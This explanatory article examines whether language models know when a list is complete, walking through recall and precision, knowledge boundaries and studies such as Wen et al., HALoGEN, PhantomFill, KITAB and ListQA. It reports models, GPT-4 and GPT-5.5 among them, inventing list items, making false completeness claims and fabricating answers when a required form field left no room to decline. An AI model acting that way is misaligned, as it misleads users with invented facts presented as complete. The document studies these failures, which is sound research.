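# Whether GPT-4-style language models know when they have run out of answers to a list question

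## What it means for a model to know that its list is finished

A list question asks for every item in a set. One example is "Which novels make up Émile Zola's Rougon-Macquart cycle?" A full answer has twenty titles. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes titles one at a time, such as *Germinal*, *Nana* and *L'Assommoir*. After each title, it can write another, stop without comment, or add that the list is complete.

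That last sentence is a completeness claim, a statement by the model that its list contains everything there is or everything it knows. Whether to believe it depends on how well the model recognises its knowledge boundary, the limit beyond which it no longer answers reliably from what it learned in training. Wen, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, often failed to recognise that boundary on questions with many answers.

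### How a model comes to stop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the procedure in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. One token in the vocabulary is an end-of-sequence marker, or stop token, and the answer ends when the software picks it.

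So a model ends a list the same way it writes a title. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, split the probability of a whole list into decisions about what to write next and a decision about when to stop:

p(list) = p(e₁) × p(e₂ | e₁) × … × p(eₖ | e₁ … eₖ₋₁) × p(stop | e₁ … eₖ)

Each e is an item, and every probability also depends on the question. Any check of which Zola novels remain would have to happen inside the computation that produces the probabilities, because the software has no separate step that consults an inventory. A model may have learned to make the stop token likely when it has nothing correct left to add, or when the list reaches ten or twelve entries, a typical length for lists of novels. The finished text can look the same in both cases. The model also produces the words "that is all I know" token by token, and nothing in that procedure guarantees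 that they are true.

Because a model's output is partly random, the same question can produce a longer list on one run than on another. A single list is therefore a sample of what the model can do. Some answers also end only because they reach the operator's length limit, so where they stop is not evidence of what the model knows.

The titles come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a model picks up facts as it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that names Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*: by learning to predict her name, the model learns who wrote the book. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its trained weights, without documents or search. A closed-book test allows only this knowledge, so it excludes the effect of web search, which many chat products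 now use and which partly determines the limits of their lists.

The same procedure also writes falsehoods, just as fluently. This is usually called hallucination, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as the production of plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. In a list, a wrong title can follow ten correct ones with no change of tone.

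### Three sets and two claims

Judging a list requires distinguishing three sets of items. The true set contains every item that satisfies the question. The known set contains the correct items that the model can produce or recognise under some form of questioning, whether or not it listed them. The given list is what the model wrote on this occasion.

Some questions have no usable true set. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how people judge whether collections of facts are complete, gives the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. Playing the violin surely counts, and going for a walk or eating chocolate might. It is therefore impossible to judge whether a model has listed all of his hobbies. The member states of the United Nations and the mountains above 1,000 metres in a given country make better tests.

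"These are all there are" and "These are all I know" are different claims, and either can be true while the other is false. The first means that the given list includes everything in the true set, and one can check this in a library. The second means that the list includes everything in the known set, which requires questioning the model further to check.

A model can also have good grounds for denying that its list is complete without being able to name a missing item. Razniewski and colleagues show how a stated total can be used to measure how much of a set is missing. For example, if Marie Curie received 37 awards and a database records two, the database holds about 5% of them. Likewise, a model that has learned that a cycle has twenty novels, and has listed fourteen, can report that six are missing. If it can name only those fourteen, this is the best answer it can give.

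The second claim has a precedent in logic. Levesque's *All I Know* extended a logic of belief so that a formula could state that an agent believes only a certain proposition. Someone who believes that *Nana* belongs to the cycle may believe many other things about Zola, but someone who believes only that has no further titles to offer. An ordinary quiz tests whether a model believes each item, one at a time, and a model could pass many such quizzes without being able to tell when it had run out of answers.

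### A worked example

Suppose a model knows fourteen of the twenty novels in Zola's Rougon-Macquart cycle, though a leading model of 2026 may well know them all. It lists twelve titles and then writes that it knows no others. Ten of the titles are correct, but the other two, *Thérèse Raquin* and *Lourdes*, are Zola novels from outside the cycle.

Recall is the share of correct items that the list contains. It is 10/20, or 50%, when measured against all the correct titles, and 10/14, or 71%, when measured against the correct titles the model knows. Precision, the share of listed items that are correct, is 10/12, or 83%. The list has ten omissions (correct titles it leaves out) and two false inclusions (listed titles that don't belong). The claim is false because the model knows four of the ten omitted titles. The two false inclusions lower precision but don't affect whether the list is missing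 anything.

Researchers often combine recall and precision into one number, F1, their harmonic mean. For a list, F1 is twice the number of correct items divided by the sum of the list's length and the size of the true set, here 20/32, or 0.63. The lower of the two scores affects F1 more, and F1 can never exceed twice that score.

Two other models with the same fourteen titles might both list all fourteen. One then stops and truthfully makes the same claim, while the other invents six more titles to reach twenty.

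| What the model does | Correct / listed | Recall (true set) | Recall (known set) | Precision | F1 (true set) | Known titles left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early, with two false titles | 10 / 12 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 4 |
| Lists what it knows and stops | 14 / 14 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Lists what it knows, then invents six | 14 / 20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

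The top row shows early stopping, where the model ends its list while it still knows correct items that it has not given. The bottom row shows running on, where the model adds false items after it has given all the correct ones it knows. A model can also include a false item before it runs out of correct ones. The model that listed *Thérèse Raquin* still knew four correct titles that it had not given, so it had mistaken a fact about Zola rather than failed to notice that it had run out. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for both early stopping and running on. They asked models for everything they had learned about a topic, no more and no less, reasoning that a model without a sense of how much it knew would either recall too little or make up the rest.

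F1 is a poor measure of whether a model knows that its list is finished. It ranks the model that invents six novels above the one that stops early. A model that knows only five of the titles, lists those five, and says it knows no others gets the lowest F1 of all, 0.40, although it has judged the end of its knowledge perfectly. Recall and precision against the true set measure how good the list is. Testing whether the model knew that it was finished also requires the known set.

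Even counting the correct items takes some care, because one item can have several names. *L'Assommoir* has appeared in English as *The Drinking Den*, and a model might list both. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a test that includes list questions, first uses a program to standardize spelling and format and find exact matches. A second language model then decides whether each leftover answer is an alias or translation of an item in the reference list. Each answer can match only one reference item, and each reference item only one answer, so a novel listed under two titles earns credit once.

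Omissions are also harder to find than false inclusions. Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can see a false inclusion on the page and challenge it. To find an omission, the reviewer has to redo much of the listing.

### What counts as knowing

The number fourteen depends on what counts as knowing, and the size of the known set changes with how one asks the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note in *Inside-Out* that the research literature has no well-defined notion of what it means for a language model to know a fact.

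In free recall, the tester simply asks the model to name the novels. This is the closest to what users do, but one attempt can easily miss some. With repeated sampling, the tester repeats the request many times and pools the correct titles, so the known set can only grow with more attempts. In a recognition test, the tester shows the model a title, such as *La Terre*, and asks whether it belongs. That is usually easier, but a model that answers yes to everything will "recognise" all twenty, so the tester has to mix in titles that don't belong, such as *Thérèse Raquin*, and count the wrong yeses.

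Different ways of testing what a model knows can give very different results. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions (for example, from a band to the venue of its first gig, and from the venue to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Almost all the models did worse on the backward questions than on the forward ones, but this difference disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice. Part of the gap between encoding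 and knowing comes from the strict definition, since a model that failed one of the four questions was counted as not knowing the fact. Each fact also had a single answer, so the result applies to lists only by analogy. Still, it would be surprising if models that fail to recall single facts this often could recall every member of a long list.

Repeated sampling can also miss answers that a model may know. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 tries. Such an answer belongs in the known set by their definition, which rests on ranking right answers above wrong ones. It is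 of little use to someone with a chat window, though, because no realistic amount of asking would produce it.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, names both the strict and the generous measure. The strict one, the outward boundary, covers what a model gets right in every wording a tester has tried. The generous one, the parametric boundary, covers whatever at least one wording would elicit. The choice between them can change whether a model's claim to have finished its list counts as true. If pooled free recall yields fourteen Zola titles but the model correctly recognises eighteen, then the truthful model in the middle row of the table has left out four titles it knows. A tester has to choose the form of questioning before scoring the claim, and report it with the result.

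### What a missing title means to the reader

Someone who doesn't find *La Terre* in the model's list can conclude that it isn't part of the cycle only if they assume the list is complete. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two assumptions about databases. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that one cannot derive from the database counts as false, whereas under the open-world assumption it may still be true.

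Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small database entry that records Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. On the closed-world reading, she was not a citizen of Australia, while on the open-world reading, whether she was is unknown. The closed-world reading is right about Australia, but it wrongly implies that she was not a citizen of Russia or France, because the entry omits those citizenships too. The closed-world reading suits a company's staff records, where someone has taken care to enter everybody. Large collections assembled from the web generally require the open-world reading.

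The claim "These are all there are" gives the reader reason to switch from the open-world reading of the list to the closed one. A reader who trusts the claim will conclude that *La Terre* is not in the cycle, because it is not on the list. But Zola published it in 1887 as part of the cycle. The omission alone would only have left the reader uninformed, but the added claim leads the reader to a false belief, even though every title on the list is correct.

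"These are all I know" supports a weaker conclusion. The reader can't tell from it whether *La Terre* belongs on the list, only that there is no point in asking this model for more. Even that is bad advice from the model that stopped at twelve, since one more question might have brought out some of the four other titles it could produce.

A model that ends a list without comment can still imply that the list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate this kind of implication with a sentence saying that Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school. Most people conclude that she had no other daughters, though the sentence doesn't rule them out. Someone who asks for all of a writer's novels and gets twelve titles is likely to draw the same kind of conclusion. But if the model simply stops, a tester has no statement to mark true or false. To get one, the tester has to question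 the model further, most simply by asking for more until it declines.

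## Asking GPT-4 for more until it says there is no more

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, for a paper at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They asked GPT-4 for a list, asked for more, and then asked again. They checked the last answers in each list and searched the replies for statements that GPT-4 had nothing to add. The results describe only GPT-4-Turbo as it stood in 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced it.

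Wen and colleagues looked for the point within a list where a model's knowledge runs out. Earlier work on knowledge boundaries had mostly sorted questions into those a model can answer and those it can't, but a model may know thirty answers to a list question and then start guessing.

### Writing the questions and collecting the lists

A language model wrote the questions. The team first had it propose subject areas, then prompted it repeatedly within each area. The prompt was written in the voice of a professor who needed to test students, and it offered a $100 tip for a perfect set of questions. Each question had to begin "Tell me a list of", combine several conditions, and have answers that stay the same from year to year. The prompt also ruled out exact numbers and vague words such as "popular" and "important".

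This produced 953 questions in 32 areas. One asks for deserts where an ancient sea once lay, and another for female Victorian writers whose work focuses on social reform. Not every question follows the rules. For example, one asks for "famous" lighthouses on Atlantic islands, and "famous" is no clearer than "popular".

GPT-4 answered each question in three rounds. The first prompt contained only the question. The second and third also contained everything GPT-4 had already listed and a request for more, such as "Tell me more animals unique to Australia." The three replies together contained an average of 52 answers per question.

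Wen and colleagues called the last 25% of each list, 13 answers on average, "ambiguous". They reasoned that a model, like a person, tends to start with the answers it is surest of. In a list of animals unique to Australia, for example, the red kangaroo comes early and the echidna comes late. (The echidna is a wrong answer, because one species also lives in New Guinea.) "Late answers" is a plainer name, since the cut depends only on position and nobody measured how confident GPT-4 was in any answer.

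The team checked the late answers with Microsoft Copilot, which could search the web and labelled each answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable. GPT-4 then judged the same answers without searching, a form of self-evaluation. The prompt for this step included worked examples and told GPT-4 to think step by step, which gave it a chance to reason about each item that it hadn't had while writing the list.

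### What the late answers contained

GPT-4 gave at least one incorrect or unverifiable answer to 82.90% of the questions. Of the late answers, 40.15% were incorrect or unverifiable. For about 7% of the questions, GPT-4 responded that it had listed everything.

About 17% of questions had no bad answers among their thirteen late answers. If the bad answers were spread evenly, nearly every question would have had at least one, so they must cluster in some questions. This could be because GPT-4 ran out of answers to some questions and not to others, or because some questions were harder.

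The next table sets Copilot's labels against GPT-4's own judgements. Each number is a percentage of all late answers.

| Copilot's label | GPT-4 judged it incorrect | GPT-4 judged it correct | GPT-4 judged it unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 20.98 | 8.37 | 2.25 | 31.60 |
| Correct | 9.30 | 47.77 | 2.78 | 59.85 |
| Unverifiable | 3.30 | 3.73 | 1.52 | 8.55 |
| Total | 33.58 | 59.87 | 6.55 | 100.00 |

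The 40.15% is the sum of the 31.60% that Copilot marked incorrect and the 8.55% it couldn't verify. An obscure but true answer could easily be in the unverified group, so 31.60% is the safer figure for false inclusions.

More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that GPT-4 rejected a third of the late answers, all of which it had written itself. It rejected two-thirds of those that Copilot marked incorrect, so it had often listed false items that it could recognise as false when asked about them one at a time. Chen and colleagues later found a similar gap in other models, which were good at judging whether an item belonged to a set but could not reliably write the set out. Keeping only the late answers that GPT-4 accepted on review would have raised the correct share from 60% to 80%, but it would also have removed a fifth of the correct answers.

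Wen and colleagues treat every disagreement between GPT-4 and Copilot as a sign that the answer is beyond GPT-4's knowledge. They report total disagreement as 28.47% in their results and 28.77% in their introduction, but the six disagreeing cells add up to 29.73%, a discrepancy too small to matter.

The quality of the labels in the table matters more, because they seem to come from Copilot alone. Eleven annotators with master's degrees reviewed Copilot's work, but only for a separate comparison that used 200 of the questions. Copilot also ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so it may have shared some of GPT-4's mistakes, which would make the two agree too often.

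At least one of the published labels is doubtful. GPT-4 accepted Portsmouth Harbor Light as a lighthouse on an Atlantic island, and the paper presents this as an error. But the lighthouse stands in New Castle, New Hampshire, a town that lies entirely on islands. The most reliable figure in the table is therefore the 20.98% in the top left corner, which covers answers that Copilot rejected after searching the web and GPT-4 rejected when it rechecked them.

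There is also no matching error rate for the first 75% of the answers, so the table can't show that errors became more common as the lists went on, which was the reason for singling out the late answers.

### Sixty-seven capitals

One question asked for "world capitals where more than two languages are considered official". GPT-4's answers, pooled over the three rounds, came to 67.

The list starts with a mixture of good and bad answers. Singapore and Luxembourg City belong, because Singapore has four official languages and Luxembourg three. Montreal (second), Johannesburg (sixth) and Biel (eighth) are not capitals. With Johannesburg, GPT-4 seems to have picked the wrong city in a country that qualifies, since South Africa has more than two official languages.

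At item 23 the list switches to alphabetical order by country, starting with Albania, Andorra, Azerbaijan, Bahrain and Bangladesh. At item 48 it reaches the United Arab Emirates, where GPT-4 gives the capital as Dubai instead of Abu Dhabi. A second, less orderly pass then starts with Australia and adds countries that the first pass skipped, such as Chad, Croatia, Costa Rica and Egypt. The list ends with Slovenia.

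The alphabetical order suggests that GPT-4 had stopped recalling multilingual capitals and was going through a list of countries. It skipped some, so it may still have been filtering them, but only weakly. The list includes Riyadh, San José, Santo Domingo and Cairo, each the capital of a country with one official language. Item 58 (Cairo) reads just like item 9 (Singapore), so a reader couldn't tell from the wording that GPT-4 had kept going after it ran out of answers.

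But item 59 is Port Vila, the capital of Vanuatu, which has three official languages: Bislama, English and French. Sarajevo, at item 28, has a good claim too. So this was not running on in the strict sense, because GPT-4 started on the alphabet and gave false answers while many correct ones remained. Some of those it missed were fairly easy, including Pretoria and Harare, the capital of Zimbabwe, which has sixteen official languages.

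The list also shows a weakness in the 25% rule. The last quarter of 67 answers begins at about item 51. Montreal, Johannesburg, Biel and Dubai come before that, among what Wen and colleagues call "common-sense answers", so none of them would count towards the 40.15%.

GPT-4 showed a different sign of running out of answers when it listed foods rich in vitamin A but low in fat. It began to repeat itself towards the end of the 78-item list, even though its earlier replies were still in its context. "Cantaloupe" is item 10 and "Cantaloupes" is item 62, and guavas, papayas, passion fruit, kiwi fruit, honeydew melon and raspberries are all repeated by item 74. Raspberries did not belong on the list at all. When the team asked GPT-4 which vitamins they are rich in, it replied that they contain only small amounts of vitamin A.

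Repeated answers are easier to detect than false ones, because finding them requires no outside source. They may therefore be the more practical warning that the model is running out of answers.

### What the 7% measures

Wen and colleagues found these questions, about 7% of the 953 (fewer than 70), by searching the replies for phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm afraid". That search would miss a plain "There are no others". It could also pick up a reply in which GPT-4 apologises for repeating an item and then keeps listing.

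In the one printed example, GPT-4 apologises for any confusion and says, with the hedge "to the best of my knowledge", that its list "includes all the correct answers".

The paper doesn't report how many of these completeness claims were true. The 7% therefore measures only how often GPT-4 claimed its list was complete, not how well it judged when to make that claim.

The remaining 93% is just as hard to interpret. The team chose questions with many answers, and they estimate that hundreds of animals may be native to Australia. On a question like that, GPT-4 would be right not to say it had finished after 52. A model that knew its own limits perfectly would also have kept going on some of the 953 questions, but the dataset has no complete answer lists, so nobody can say how many.

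Still, if 82.90% of questions contained a bad answer and only about 7% contained an admission, then in at least 76% of questions GPT-4 gave a bad answer and never said that it had run out. This figure would be far off only if the keyword search missed a great many admissions or Copilot's labels were badly wrong.

There is good evidence that GPT-4 rarely declined a request for more items and often supplied false ones instead, including many that it would reject on review. The evidence that it failed to notice when it had run out of correct answers is weaker, because about 60% of the late answers were correct, so in many lists it had not yet run out. To show that a model missed that point, we would need to estimate how many more correct answers further questioning would produce.

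### A request that assumes there are more

"Tell me more animals unique to Australia" presupposes that more exist. To decline, GPT-4 had to contradict the user, and the prompt didn't list declining as an option. Some of the false answers may therefore come from a habit of complying with requests rather than a failure to notice that the list was finished. The test had no neutral follow-up for comparison, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

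Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, tested false presuppositions of this sort with 1,084 prompts that asked for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v" (there are none). Every prompt allowed the model to reply "no response" if it couldn't answer. GPT-4 did so 61% of the time. In the other 39% it gave a list, and on average 65% of the items in those lists were false.

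GPT-4 declined far more often in *HALoGEN* than in the test by Wen and colleagues, and one likely reason is that it had permission to decline. The comparison is loose, though, because every request in *HALoGEN* was impossible to satisfy, while many of the requests for more Australian animals were reasonable. Ravichander and colleagues also scored strictly, counting any reply other than an abstention as a failure. That includes the most helpful reply to a prompt that asks for three items when only two exist, which would give the two and say there is no third.

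The presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 rejected false presuppositions of another kind every time. The same team asked models to describe the "famous meeting" between pairs of people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and GPT-4 never accepted that the meeting had happened. Perhaps lists are harder because the mistake is harder to spot. Two dates are enough to rule out a meeting, but to reject a request for three items, a model has to work out that only two exist, which takes most of the work of listing them.

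Other models varied widely, and their rates did not rise steadily with size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, gave a list in 50% of cases, the 13-billion version in 95% and the 70-billion version in 80%. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of the fourteen models, at 33%.

The format of a request can still make a large difference to newer models' answers. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models a social media post that showed its number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. When answering in free prose, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required sentiment field, it invented a reaction in all 40. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", it invented none.

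GPT-5.5 could easily detect that the evidence was missing, but it still fabricated an answer when the form left no room to say so. A request for "ten more" could have a similar effect on a model that can recall only four, although filling in a form about a post is a different task from recalling a list.

Some details complicate the main result. In a second experiment, Usman asked about a customer's phone call that no one had transcribed, using a form that required a minimum number of complaints. This requirement was the closest thing in the study to a demand for more items, yet GPT-5.5 made up complaints in only 3 of 20 trials. Offering a way to avoid making up an answer also didn't help every model, as all nine open models in the study and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually ignored it.

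### Correct answers that GPT-4 left out

Wen and colleagues also wanted to find correct answers that GPT-4 had missed. Asking GPT-4 again for more answers was inefficient because, when they gave it the existing answers as examples, about 53% of the words in its new answers repeated words in the old ones. Increasing the randomness of its output didn't help either, since GPT-4 began to produce scrambled text after a few words.

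They turned instead to a second model, LLaMA-2-13B, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They made it less likely to repeat what GPT-4 had already listed by changing the score of every token at each step:

y₂ = y₁ − λEE⁺Δy

Here y₁ holds the model's ordinary scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. The model computes them by multiplying a large matrix E by a vector x that represents the text so far, so y₁ = Ex. The paper calls these scores probabilities, but they become probabilities only after one more step. The software picks the next token using the adjusted scores, y₂.

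Δy marks the answers already given. Its entry is 1/n for the first token of each existing answer, where n is the number of such tokens, and zero for every other token. Subtracting a multiple of Δy alone would lower the scores of only those tokens, so "pea" would become less likely but the score of "peas" would not change.

That is why the formula includes EE⁺. E⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of E, and multiplying it by Δy gives the vector whose scores come closest to Δy. Multiplying that vector by E turns it back into scores. The match can't be exact, because the vector has 5,120 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Some of the penalty therefore also falls on tokens that the model represents in a similar way, such as "peas". The team set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 80. With fifty existing answers, each non-zero entry in Δy is only about 0.02, so the penalty on each token is much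 smaller than 80.

A simple penalty on the existing answers produced most of the benefit. On the 200 questions with human review, the share of LLaMA's answers that counted as beyond GPT-4's knowledge was 30.0% with ordinary prompting, 47.0% with the simple penalty and 48.1% with the full formula. The team ran no significance tests, so the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance.

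Wen and colleagues sort the answers from both models into four categories, which overlap.

| Category | Who gave the answer | What puts it there | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified answer | GPT-4 | The label is incorrect or unverifiable | 40.15% |
| Inaccurate evaluation | GPT-4 | GPT-4's judgement differs from the label | 29.73% (sum of the cells) |
| Hidden correct answer | LLaMA-2 only | The label is correct | 75.12% |
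| Unexpected wrong evaluation | LLaMA-2 only | GPT-4's judgement differs from the label | 62.43% |

The full breakdown suggests a less dramatic reading of the 75.12% than the figure does on its own. Alone, it appears to mean that three-quarters of what a much weaker model added was correct, although GPT-4 had omitted it.

| Label for LLaMA-2's answer | GPT-4 judged it incorrect | GPT-4 judged it correct | GPT-4 judged it unverifiable | Total |
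|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.04 | 9.53 | 11.31 | 20.88 |
| Correct | 23.97 | 37.54 | 13.61 | 75.12 |
| Unverifiable | 3.18 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 4.01 |

The table probably leaves out most of the answers LLaMA gave. If it were complete, GPT-4 would have rejected almost none of LLaMA's incorrect answers but about a third of its correct ones, and it did not judge its own late answers that badly. The four categories have no place for an incorrect answer that GPT-4 also judged incorrect, or for an unverifiable one that it judged unverifiable, and those two cells are empty or nearly so. The table probably covers only answers that the team had already classed as beyond GPT-4's knowledge, which the paper's introduction puts at nearly half of LLaMA's candidates. If so, somewhat over a third of the candidates, rather than three-quarters, were correct answers that GPT-4 had omitted.

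LLaMA's list of multilingual capitals fits the lower figure better. Its 20 suggestions include Toronto, Hong Kong and São Paulo, none of which is a national capital. It also repeats Brussels, Ottawa and Moscow (as "Moskva") from GPT-4's list. LLaMA did find Malabo, the capital of Equatorial Guinea, whose official languages are Spanish, French and Portuguese. GPT-4 rejected Malabo and, when the team asked about it directly, named two official languages, Spanish and Pidgin English.

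The 62.43% error rate includes every case in which GPT-4 called an answer unverifiable and the label was something else, which comes to 24.92% of the table. But Wen and colleagues also cite these cases as evidence that GPT-4 recognises the limits of its knowledge, which is inconsistent with counting them as errors. If they aren't counted as errors, the rate falls to 37.51%, and even this figure is based on a selection of answers that leaves out most of the ones GPT-4 got right.

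Some of the supposed mistakes may not be mistakes either. The paper lists Rome as a case where GPT-4's judgement conflicts with the label. GPT-4 rejected Rome as a capital with more than two official languages, so the label must have been "correct" or "unverifiable". Italy's official language is Italian, so GPT-4 appears to have been right.

One comparison doesn't depend on which answers the table leaves out, because every correct answer from LLaMA counts as a hidden correct answer. GPT-4 accepted half of these when shown them (37.54 out of 75.12). If recognizing an answer counts as knowing it, GPT-4 knew those answers but had not listed them. Half is probably an overestimate, since GPT-4 also accepted some false answers, and too many answers are missing from the table to work out how often. The researchers ended the conversation after three rounds, and GPT-4 might have listed some of the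 omitted answers in a fourth, so most of these omissions don't count as early stopping.

### Later models

Wen and colleagues planned to test more advanced models, but nobody appears to have published results from the same procedure on one. Among newer list tests, *ListQA* (2026) covers 34 models with up to 675 billion parameters and *KnowledgeBerg* covers a range of open models, but in both the model answers each list question once and isn't asked for more. These tests therefore can't show whether a 2026 model would say it had finished.

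A rerun would also have to deal with the transcript that builds up over several rounds. By the third round, it contained GPT-4's own earlier mistakes, which may have made further mistakes more likely. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in longer conversations, counted how often GPT-5 repeated such mistakes. Of 299 incorrect references in its first reply, only 16, or about 5%, turned up again in later ones. This count covers only repeated references, so it doesn't show whether the early errors led to new ones.

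Changing the follow-up and the questions would matter more. A tester could ask "Are there any others? If not, say so", which permits a refusal without assuming one. The tester could ask this after both complete and incomplete lists, and count how often the model claims to have finished in each case. A model that can tell the difference should make the claim far more often after the complete lists. This only works for questions with a complete answer key, which the 953 questions lack.

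## Checking a list against a complete reference

A tester with a complete answer key can count the items a list leaves out. Wen and colleagues had no keys, so they could check the capitals GPT-4 listed but couldn't say how many it had missed. But making a key complete and deciding whether a listed item matches an entry in it are both harder than they look.

### Every book by one author

In an early test with answer keys, Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2023, *KITAB*) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for books by 611 authors. For example, they asked for all the books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. Other questions restricted the first or last letter of the title, its number of words, or whether it contained the name of a person or a city. The researchers took the answer keys from Open Library, an online catalogue, and cross-checked them against Wikidata.

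GPT-4 answered 8,239 questions with one such restriction under three conditions. In the table, completeness is another name for recall.

| What GPT-4 had to work with | Listed titles not by the author | By the author, but breaking the restriction | Correct | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 26% | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| An instruction to list all the author's books first, then filter them | 33% | 19% | 49% | 26% |
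| The full list of the author's books | 0% | 21% | 78% | 70% |

When given only the question, GPT-4 left out three-quarters of the correct books, and half of the books it listed were wrong. Having it first list all the author's books barely helped. 42% of the titles in that first list were not by the author, and many of them remained after the filtering.

The bottom row is a useful control because GPT-4 didn't have to recall any titles, yet it still missed 30% of the correct ones. For example, GPT-4 was given a list of all García Márquez's books and asked for the titles ending in "a". It chose *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*, but the right answers were *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*. Completeness in this condition was 88% for restrictions on the publication year, which was printed beside each title, but only 46% for restrictions on the last letter.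 So some of the omissions in the top row are probably failures to apply the restriction, and aren't evidence of which books GPT-4 knew.

A length limit may account for a few more omissions. When GPT-4 was given only the question, it had 400 tokens to list the titles and give a reason for each, enough for perhaps ten books. Some authors had far more correct titles than that. But in the second condition the limit was 3,000 tokens and completeness rose by only two points, so the limit can't have been the main cause.

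The keys also omit some real books and include entries that don't belong. Abdin and colleagues searched the web for titles they had marked as not by the author. In 5% of a sample of GPT-4's answers, at least one of these was a real book by that author that Open Library lacked. The key for García Márquez has 31 entries, which include *One Hundred Years of Solitude* twice, an issue of the magazine *Granta*, and a "Harvard Diss Romance Set" from 1942, when he was a schoolboy. Any sensible list of his books would be marked incomplete against this key, so the completeness figures are probably a little too low.

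### Choosing questions with a fixed answer

An author's collected works are hard to define as a set because of translations, anthologies and retitled editions. *ListQA*, from Amazon, uses smaller, more clearly defined sets. Its annotators wrote 9,045 questions from the rows of Wikipedia tables. Each answer had to have between three and ten items, though the longest has eight and the median is four.

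The annotators put dates in the questions so that the answer keys would stay valid. For example, a list of the branches a café chain opened from 2000 to 2024 stays correct even as the chain's current branches change. The annotators also excluded questions that depend on taste, such as which ten vegan restaurants in New York are the best.

A second annotator then checked every question against its table. The team discarded 10% of the questions and corrected another 51%, mostly for typing errors and vague wording. In a later audit of 481 questions, it found errors in eight, or 1.7%. That rate is low, but the audit compared each key with the same table the annotator had used. If the table omits an item, a model that supplies it loses marks for a correct answer.

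Adding dates may also make the questions harder. Every model did worse on dated questions than on timeless ones, perhaps because facts tied to particular years appear less often in training text. A low score on dated questions may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would list the planets or Shakespeare's plays.

### Matching the list to the key

A model often words a title differently from the key. Abdin and colleagues accepted a title if it contained a title in the key, if a title in the key contained it, or if the two were at least 80% alike letter by letter. This rule accepts titles with a missing subtitle, but it can also accept false ones when a title in the key is short. The key for Johnston McCulley, who created Zorro, includes a book called *Demon*, so any invented title with "demon" in it would count as his.

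*ListQA* uses a stricter method. A program first scores the word overlap between every listed item and every item in the key, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judges whether the two items in each pair mean the same thing. Unpaired listed items count as wrong.

One question was which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won as of 2024. The answer key has four awards, and Qwen 3.5 122B, an open model from Alibaba, listed seven. The table below gives the overlap for each pair of names, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both names.

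| Listed by the model | Best International Feature Film | Best Production Design | Best Cinematography | Best Original Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Picture | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Best Director | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Best International Feature Film | **1.00** | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Best Cinematography | 0.33 | 0.40 | **1.00** | 0.40 |
| Best Production Design | 0.29 | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0.33 |
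| Best Original Score | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 | **1.00** |
| Best Sound | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A simpler program might go down the list and give each item its closest free partner. It would pair Best Picture with Best Cinematography because they share the word "Best", and the correct answer, Best Cinematography, could then no longer be paired with itself. Choosing the pairing with the highest total avoids this. That pairing matches each correct award with itself, for a total of 4.00, and leaves Best Picture, Best Director and Best Sound without partners. Precision is 4/7, or 57%, recall is 4/4, and F1 is 2 × 4 / (7 + 4), or 0.73.

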